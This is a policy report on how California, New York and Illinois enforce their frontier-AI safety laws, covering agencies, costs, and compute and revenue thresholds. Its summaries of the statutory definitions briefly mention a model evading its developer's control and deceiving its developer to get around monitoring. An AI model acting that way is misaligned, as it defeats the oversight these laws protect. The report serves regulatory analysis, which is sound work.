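# How a state agency could enforce AI safety laws and certify large models

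## What do the state AI safety laws require, and who enforces them?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The laws apply to the companies that build these models (developers) and aim to reduce the risk of rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must publish how they manage the risk, follow what they have published, and report certain incidents to the state. None of the laws sets a safety test that a model must pass before release. To enforce developers' duties, a state has to know who the developers are, learn what they do internally, and prove violations in court.

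### The terms the laws share

The three laws use almost identical definitions. A developer trains a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand machines, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need almost four months to do that many. The count includes later training that adapts a finished model, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on adapting the result has exceeded the threshold.

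A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue, combined with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Most duties apply only to this group. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report when it releases a model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law names only large frontier developers.

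The harm that the laws address is "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
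- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model's bad financial advice cost its users a billion dollars, the loss would fall outside the definition, because bad advice is none of these. The definition also excludes a fall in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

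Developers must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes about. It also covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, if someone dies or is injured. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed, so the theft of a model's weights would not qualify if nobody was hurt.

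Developers disclose most of the required information in two documents. In the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the protections it then applies, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. The second document is a transparency report, which must accompany each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent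 to which outside evaluators took part.

### From SB 1047 to the present laws

The three laws descend from SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, adopt safety protocols before training began, and undergo a yearly outside audit, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

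After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their June 2025 report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the legislature, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators narrowed it further before passing it. According to the committee, concessions to opponents included dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and cutting the maximum penalty by 90%. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

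New York took a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a form that would have forbidden developers to release models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The original bill also required an outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after securing a promise of amendments. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the act's text with one modelled on California's law.

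Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is modeled on California's law but also requires the yearly audit that California and New York had dropped. In September 2026, California added two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state designates independent verification organizations, which are AI auditors it considers competent to assess AI risks.

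Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three frontier laws together amount to a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models across the country. That standard still consists mostly of disclosure requirements. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

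### Duties and responsible bodies

The table below is based on the statutes: SB 53 for California, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* for the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Secondary accounts can be out of date. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes to New York a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties, but the amended text contains neither.

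| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at New York's accredited universities is exempt | The same two groups as in California |
| Main duties | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; protection of whistleblowers | As in California, without whistleblower protection; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement, pay a fee and undergo a yearly independent audit |
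| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General for whistleblower reports | An office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports |
| Who may make rules | No body has a general power; the Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature | The DFS office | No body has a general power; the emergency agency sets the form of the disclosure statement |
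| Who may sue | Only the Attorney General for civil penalties; employees may sue over retaliation | The Attorney General; the DFS office can itself fine developers over disclosure statements and unpaid charges | Only the Attorney General for the main penalties; the emergency agency can fine as in New York |
| Starting dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

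No state gives all the work to a single body. In California, three bodies share it. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Its only rulemaking power is to designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, which developers may then follow instead. The Department of Technology reviews each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but only the legislature can change them. The Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

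New York comes closest to having a conventional regulator. DFS supervises the state's banks and insurers, and its new office can issue regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts this among the clearest departures from the California model. The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run, since the office can use it to fill gaps without a new statute. For example, it could require developers to send it their safety frameworks, which the act only requires them to post online.

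In Illinois, the emergency agency administers the act in consultation with the Attorney General. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), would have had the state's Department of Innovation and Technology review the definitions, a role the act does not give it. The bill's last recorded action was a referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.

Which agency receives incident reports affects what the state's lawyers know. A California developer reports an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which "may" pass the report on to other state agencies but has no duty to send it to the Attorney General. New York's office must at least consider doing so. In Illinois, developers report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General at the same time.

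### Four acts of enforcement

Enforcement covers four separate acts: collecting statements from developers, checking whether those statements are true, certifying that a model or developer meets a requirement, and punishing violations. The three laws provide for some of these acts much more fully than others.

The laws' provisions for collecting information are the best developed. Developers must publish or file documents on a schedule, and members of the public can also report incidents. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed this public channel among the state law's main achievements when Newsom signed it. The documents are still the developer's own account. A developer may black out passages in the published versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it keeps the full version for five years. In California, it can also set its own reasonable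 schedule for the summaries on internal use, while New York's office must approve any departure from the three-month default.

Checking those accounts means comparing them with what happened inside the company. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it assigns nobody to examine whether a developer follows its safety framework, and it gives the office no power of its own to inspect a developer or demand records. The New York act has no inspection clause either. Illinois assigns the checking to a private auditor hired by the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. That is a fair description of the auditor's role, but state officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report.

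None of the three laws has a state agency certify a model. As with a license, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither law requires the agency to judge the model before accepting the filing. The closest thing to certification is in Illinois, where the lead auditor signs to certify the results of the audit. Those results concern the developer's compliance with its legal duties, so the auditor could truthfully sign even if the developer complied in full with a weak safety framework and released a dangerous model.

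The attorneys general are mainly responsible for penalizing violations. They can seek up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeated one in New York and Illinois. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own safety framework. The last of these makes promises that the company could once have dropped at will legally binding, so each developer writes much of the standard by which the state will judge it. The legislative findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the Assembly committee's analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A breach is easier to prove when a developer has committed itself to precise tests and thresholds,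 so developers run less risk if they write in generalities. New York's version discourages this a little by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

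## Could a state technology department do the work?

SB 53 divides California's share of the work among three bodies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had proposed giving most of that work to a single division in spring 2024, in drafts of his earlier bill, SB 1047. The Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology, would have received developers' filings, written detailed guidance for them and advised the Attorney General on violations. Legislators removed the division before they passed SB 1047, but the drafts describe its duties in enough detail to judge what staff and powers it would have needed and whether a technology department was a sensible place for it.

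### What the division would have done

The last version to place the division in the Department of Technology dates from June 5, 2024: the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A developer of such a model would have dealt with the division at five stages:

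- Before training, the developer could claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties if it could give reasonable assurance that the model would not come close to having a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. It had to send the division a certification that gave the basis for the claim. Earlier drafts called this claim a "positive safety determination".
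- A developer without an exemption had to adopt a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's safety framework, and send the division a copy. If it changed the protocol, it had 10 business days to send the new version.
- After training, the developer tested the model for hazardous capabilities. No more than 30 days after release, it had to certify its conclusions and include its test methods and results.
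- Every year, it certified that it was meeting the bill's safety duties.
- If a safety incident occurred, it had 72 hours to report it.

Developers would have made all these certifications under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie in one would have been a crime. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign the annual certification. It would have described the model's hazardous capabilities and test results, and assessed the risk that the developer could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent harm. It would also have had to contain any other useful information the division asked for, so the division could have lengthened the form without a new statute.

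The division's staff would have reviewed the certifications each year and published a summary of their findings. They would also have published anonymized incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Much of their influence, though, would have come from the standards and best practices that the bill directed the division to issue. Developers without an exemption would have had to implement these, along with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, so in practice the division would have had something close to a power to make rules. For example, if it had advised developers to keep the weights of unreleased models on machines with no internet connection, those developers would have had to do it.

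A developer could also have lost its exemption because of the division's work. A developer could not rely on an exemption if it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable once the division, NIST or another developer of a comparable model had identified it. If the division published a warning about a risk, that risk would therefore have counted as foreseeable for every developer.

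The division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits, and the Judicial Council, which sets rules for California's courts, would have been free to adopt them. In drafting them, the division had to consider whether a developer's protocol was more or less rigorous than those of comparable developers. Its staff would have been well placed to compare the protocols, with all of them on file. The division also had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency.

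Private firms could have done part of the checking. Under an optional scheme in the bill, the division would have accredited them for three years at a time to certify that developers followed its standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists two more tasks for the division that were no longer in the June text: hosting confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaching antitrust law, and giving legislators technical advice on request.

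To pay for this work, the division would have charged developers fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of the work. The fees would have gone into a special fund, and the division could have spent them only after the legislature appropriated the money.

The division could not fine anyone, and only the Attorney General could sue. The bill also did not give the division power to inspect a developer, test a model or delay a release. It explicitly let the division demand records only from companies that operate very large computing clusters, which had to keep information about customers that used enough capacity to train a covered model.

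If the staff had doubted a developer's claim that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen, they could have asked for more detail in the next annual certification, issued guidance that called for a harder test, or referred the matter to the Attorney General. They could also have judged the test method from the protocol, which had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But they could not have run the tests themselves unless the developer agreed to give them access to the model.

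### The department's usual work

The Department of Technology manages computing for the state government. Its director is also the state's chief information officer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that this officer advises the Governor on technology, sets standards for other departments and tries to reduce duplicated spending. The department also approves and oversees the state's technology projects, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 2024 hearing. Neither committee listed any duty that involves supervising private companies.

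The California Department of Technology is large, with a 2025–26 budget of $798.8 million, according to Industry Insider — California's *State Budget Preserves Tech Funding, Workers Get RTO Reprieve*. It also has some practical experience with AI. In *Poppy*, a budget request for 2026–27, the department asked for $1 million to expand and run a generative AI assistant for use across state departments. Staff who run such a service learn how models fail in ordinary use and how to keep data secure, but not how to tell whether a model could help build a weapon or whether a developer's test for that ability was strong enough.

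A more awkward problem was that SB 1047 allowed a conflict of interest. The June version also required the department to commission CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and let it accept private donations for the cluster. Because that section did not exclude donations from AI developers, a company could have helped pay for the cluster while a division of the same department reviewed the company's safety certification.

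### How legislators took the division apart

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, dated between March and August 2024. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee moved the division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, and placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models.

Under the California Legislature's July 3 version of the act (2024), the board would be independent of the Department of Technology and have five members. The Governor would appoint one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, and legislative leaders would choose the other two. CalCompute stayed with the department, so the board's independence also separated the regulator from the office that could take donations.

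The division's powers changed too. From 2027, it could raise or lower by regulation the amount of training compute that brought a model under the law. Only the legislature could change the minimum cost of $100 million, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed. The division also lost much of its influence over safety practices. Developers now had to "consider" its guidance, where the June 5 version had required many of them to implement it. The bill dropped the plan to accredit private certifiers. Developers would instead hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the division would publish guidance on how to conduct the audit.

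The annual certification became more useful once the executive who signed it had to explain how they had verified the company's compliance, which documents they had read and what testing supported their conclusion. An investigator who later found the certification false would have had a record of what the executive had checked.

Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. In its analysis, the privacy committee defended the bill against what it called misconceptions and wrote that it "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The committee was right on this point, because the division could not grant or refuse permission to release a model. The critics had a stronger case against the early drafts, which let an office set detailed requirements that developers had to implement before training a model.

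In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that abolished the division. According to Wiener's press release, the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement, so removing the division would simplify the structure without much affecting the state's ability to hold violators to account. The amendments also replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, after opponents had, according to the press release, misrepresented the clause.

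Wiener's reason is sound for lawsuits, since the division could never bring one, but someone also has to read the filings and notice when something is wrong. Under the California Legislature's final version of the act (2024), developers would send redacted protocols, statements of compliance and incident reports to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full protocol. The Government Operations Agency would write regulations on compute thresholds and audits, along with general safety guidance, all subject to the board's approval. This version dropped the fees and the duty to review every certification each year and publish the findings. The board now had nine members, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, but the filings would go to the Attorney General's office rather than to the board.

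Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The part of his veto message that the Assembly Appropriations Committee quoted a year later concerns the bill's focus on large models regardless of how people use them, and does not mention the choice of regulator. Anthropic, a frontier developer, raised an objection closer to the division's original purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced a letter in which the company supported SB 53 and welcomed disclosure requirements in place of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

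Under SB 53, the Department of Technology's only role is to review the law's definitions each year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. If legislators acted on that report as quickly as they passed SB 53, a new definition would apply from January 2028. The division proposed in the July version of SB 1047 could have changed the compute threshold without a new bill.

### What the work costs

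Several later proposals have official cost estimates, and SB 53 has two sets. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee reported the state Justice Department's cost forecast for the July 2025 version, under which developers would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who heads that department. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave figures for the September version, which sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

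SB 69, a separate bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a permanent AI program within the Justice Department. The program would include a team for legal and policy questions about AI and would recruit or train lawyers and technical staff. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the department's estimate.

The most ambitious proposal is a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's budget adviser, reviewed it in January. The commission's seven members would register AI companies, review their plans for preventing harm and issue certifications that they could modify or revoke each year. They could also conduct audits and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities.

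| Proposal and version | Body and main tasks | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 17, 2025 | Justice Department: receive and review incident reports, investigate, publish reports, sue | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Office of Emergency Services: review incident reports, receive summaries of internal risks | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus one-time costs |
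| SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Department of Technology: recommend changes to definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Justice Department: sue, report on whistleblower complaints | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff |
| SB 69, June 23, 2025 | Justice Department: build its own expertise in AI | $3.8 million in the first year, then $7 million a year for 28 staff and outside consultants |
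| Ballot initiative, January 2026 | New commission: certify companies, audit, investigate, issue emergency orders | Likely tens of millions of dollars a year |

The Justice Department's two forecasts both come to $250,000 a year per position, well above what the employee would earn, because the totals also cover consultants. The eight positions in the SB 53 forecast were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, so the department apparently expected to get much of its knowledge of frontier models from outside. It still expected to in 2026, when its funding request for SB 53 included about $250,000 a year for consulting, according to Eyragon, the managing editor of the trade publication Industry Insider — California.

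Splitting up the work does not seem to have saved money. In July, the Justice Department expected to handle incident reports, investigations and lawsuits for $2 million a year. By September, the Office of Emergency Services alone might need that much, and the Justice Department and the Department of Technology would have their own costs. The comparison is rough because the Office of Emergency Services had also taken on the summaries of internal risks, while the bill no longer included the audit reports. Still, each of the three bodies now needs some people who understand AI.

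The commission would cost at least ten times as much as the Justice Department's eight staff, in large part because of its powers. Certifying companies takes more work than receiving reports, which officials can file and read later. The commission would have to reach a decision on each company every year and defend it in court if the company objects. It would also need enough experts to examine a system before its developer expands it, when delay is expensive. The Legislative Analyst's Office lists hiring and retaining these experts among the commission's costs and warns that its estimate depends on how many companies the commission would regulate.

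Fees could cover any of these sums. If the Frontier Model Division had cost $7 million a year, as the SB 69 program would, and ten developers had split the bill equally, each would have paid $700,000, less than 1% of the minimum computing cost of a single covered model. The ballot initiative would charge companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue. Raising $20 million at the maximum rate would require companies with a combined $4 billion in California revenue. The initiative would also allow the state to lend the commission up to $10 million in startup money from the General Fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue.

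Under SB 53, California funds all three bodies from the General Fund and charges developers nothing for their supervision, while New York and Illinois charge large developers. An office funded by fees is less exposed to state budget shortfalls, but it depends on a few companies that could move some of their operations elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office raised a related concern that companies might change their investment in California in response to the initiative, which would affect the state's tax revenue.

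### A new agency or an existing one

The main argument for a specialist office is that the state needs staff who understand the filings. If a developer reports that its model failed to give useful help in 100 attempts to plan a biological attack, a lawyer can check that the report arrived on time and that the right person signed it. But the state needs people who have run similar tests to judge whether 100 attempts were enough, or whether a skilled user could have got better answers by rewording the questions. These specialists would also learn more from comparing several developers' reports than from reading one, which is a reason to keep the reports together. SB 53 makes this harder by sending incident reports to one office and assigning the review of the law's definitions to another.

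On the other hand, a new agency takes time and money to set up, and it would supervise only a few companies. The Attorney General already has investigators, lawyers and the power to sue. If experts in another department find a violation, they must persuade those lawyers to take the case. The SB 69 program would avoid this by placing technical staff in the same department as the lawyers. But the program would serve the department's civil and criminal divisions, so its 28 staff could spend most of their time on questions other than frontier models, such as the use of AI by employers or state agencies.

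New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already supervises private companies, and the office can impose some fines itself. The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the Department of Technology and would have needed the Attorney General for every penalty. New York's arrangement seems stronger on this point, although DFS's long record with banks does not mean that its staff can evaluate an AI model. DFS would have to hire or train people for that, as the Department of Technology would have.

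Hiring is difficult wherever the state puts the office. The people who know most about testing frontier models often work for frontier developers, which can offer them shares as well as a salary. SB 1047's final version barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. Someone who had spent years at such a company might have had to give up a valuable stake to serve, even in the seat reserved for the AI industry. Without the rule, board members could have gained or lost money through their own decisions. The rule applied to the nine board members only during their terms, so it would not have stopped them from taking jobs with developers afterward.

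Losing experts to industry would also create a security problem, because a state employee who has read several companies' confidential risk assessments would be a useful recruit for any of their competitors. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that the summaries of internal risks could also attract criminals and foreign adversaries. Their letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, said that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. That argument applies to any agency that holds the documents, and it is stronger when the documents are more detailed.

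Consultants would partly solve the hiring problem. The state can pay them for a few months when a difficult case arises instead of matching developers' salaries all year. But the same consultants may want work from the developers, and when they leave, the state keeps their report but loses most of their knowledge. A permanent team can build on what it learned from the previous year's filings. Under the SB 69 plan, consultants would also train the department's staff, which seems a better use of them than having them do the staff's work.

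The Department of Technology's experience with state computer systems makes it well suited to building a secure system for receiving and storing the filings. With a few specialists, it could also advise the legislature on definitions, as SB 53 now requires. Cost would not be a major obstacle to a larger role, since even the $7 million needed for SB 69 is less than 1% of the department's budget. But the department would have to recruit nearly all the people who could judge a safety test, and it would still have to refer every violation they found to another department's lawyers. A small technical team in the Justice Department would be closer to those lawyers and would cost about the same. To be of much use, the team would also need to see the incident reports, which the Office of Emergency Services currently has no duty to share.

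## How does the agency know which companies and models are covered?

The department that receives the filings first has to know which companies should send them. That depends on the training compute of a company's models and on the company's revenue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish these figures. A company whose largest model was trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations doesn't have to file anything, and the state may never learn how close the model came to the threshold.

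### Counting the operations

For language models, engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only those active parameters.

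Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Each token of an attempt takes two operations per parameter to generate and six more if the developer trains on it. Generating and training on 5 trillion tokens therefore adds 2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model.

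The later training counts because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data. But the wording leaves several questions open, and the answers to some of them could decide a close case.

One question is whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If the developer in the example repeated the whole first step for every token, its machines would perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, and the original run alone would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Both statutes refer only to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, so the developer could argue for the lower figure and the state for the higher one.

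The statutes also do not mention abandoned training runs, small experiments, or the compute a developer uses to have one model write training text for another. A developer could leave out all of these and still claim to have followed the text.

The law probably does not cover a company that uses little computing power to modify another company's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that amount. The result is still a frontier model if the original run counts. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the start-up used far less. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to assess their position more closely.

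The reference to intention also affects when a developer's duties begin. The developer in the example would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training if it had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, but only months later if it had decided on it afterward. State officials would need to see the company's internal plans to know which was the case.

### What an outsider can estimate

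Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind notable models, applies the formula when a developer publishes the necessary figures. Meta published them in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

Epoch AI's other main method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's maximum speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, which is often around 40%. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, this comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16% more than the formula gives. Both estimates put Llama 3.1 below the threshold, but an error of that size would put the 9 × 10^25 model in the earlier example over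 it.

Companies that sell access to closed models, which customers can use but not download, generally do not publish parameter or token counts. These companies include the developers of the leading closed models of 2026, so a state cannot look up reliable figures for them. It can sometimes learn how large a company's data centers are from construction permits, satellite images and chip purchases. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of a million billion operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. The cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If officials knew only that training had lasted between 20 and 60 days, their estimate would run from 7 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the threshold inside the range. They also could not tell from outside how much of the cluster the company had used for training rather than for serving customers.

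Test scores are another clue, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. But a small model trained on a large model's answers can score well with far less compute, so a high score is weak evidence that a model exceeded the compute threshold.

These methods are good enough to identify the largest developers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register in New York, and the agency doesn't need a precise compute estimate to tell that both are covered. Companies close to the threshold and laboratories that have released nothing are harder to identify.

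### The revenue test

The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Revenue from any type of business counts, so a laboratory with $100 million in sales would qualify as large if it belonged to a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales. If the chain owned only 30% of the laboratory and did not control it, the chain's revenue would not count.

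Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "control". This matters because technology companies hold large minority stakes in AI developers and also supply their computing power. An agency might have to read shareholder agreements to decide whether an investor can direct the developer. Revenue is easier to check for publicly traded companies, which publish audited accounts, but many AI developers are private.

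The test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding year. A developer that earns its first $500 million between January and June 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, unless its affiliates' revenue had already put it over the limit.

The test does not count investment. A new laboratory that raised $5 billion, spent $1 billion on training a model and earned $50 million would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework or have to register in New York. It would have to publish a short transparency report if it released the model, but if it used the model only internally, it would have to report only critical safety incidents. The state might not know that the laboratory had a frontier model until something went wrong.

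Small models made by distillation can fall outside the laws. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model probably does not count toward this total, because the smaller model is a new model rather than a modification of the larger one.

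New York initially tried to cover such models. Under the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That version also identified large developers by their spending, with a threshold of $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models, which would have covered the well-funded laboratory with little revenue. The March 2026 amendment removed both tests.

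### Three ways to find developers

California relies on developers to identify themselves. SB 53 has no registration requirement, so each company calculates its own compute and revenue, decides whether the law covers it, and starts publishing and reporting if so. State officials can look for safety frameworks on companies' websites, but if a company has not posted one, they cannot tell from the website whether it is violating the law or is not covered.

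A company that publicly understated its compute might not break SB 53's rule against false statements. The rule covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, and a compute figure may not count as either.

New York requires large frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company representative sets up access to the portal, confirms that they are authorized to act for it, and submits a disclosure statement.

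The statement must give every name under which the company does business, its main address and its New York offices, and three contact persons. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, a privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. For a developer whose ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially.

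The ownership list should help DIGIT find affiliates of private companies, but it is less useful for public ones, where an investor can have effective control with less than half the shares. The act's list of required contents does not mention compute, revenue or the names of models, but DIGIT can add to it because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could sensibly require the compute used for each model and the calculation behind that figure. Developers will probably have this already, since the National Law Review guide advises them to record their computing assumptions and affiliate revenue in a "coverage memorandum".

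Registration still depends on a company admitting that the law covers it. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which makes omissions easier to notice. An employee who knows that a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations can see that its name is missing and tell the state, and so can a competitor that has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. But smaller frontier developers do not have to register, so the well-funded laboratory would be missing from the list without having broken the law.

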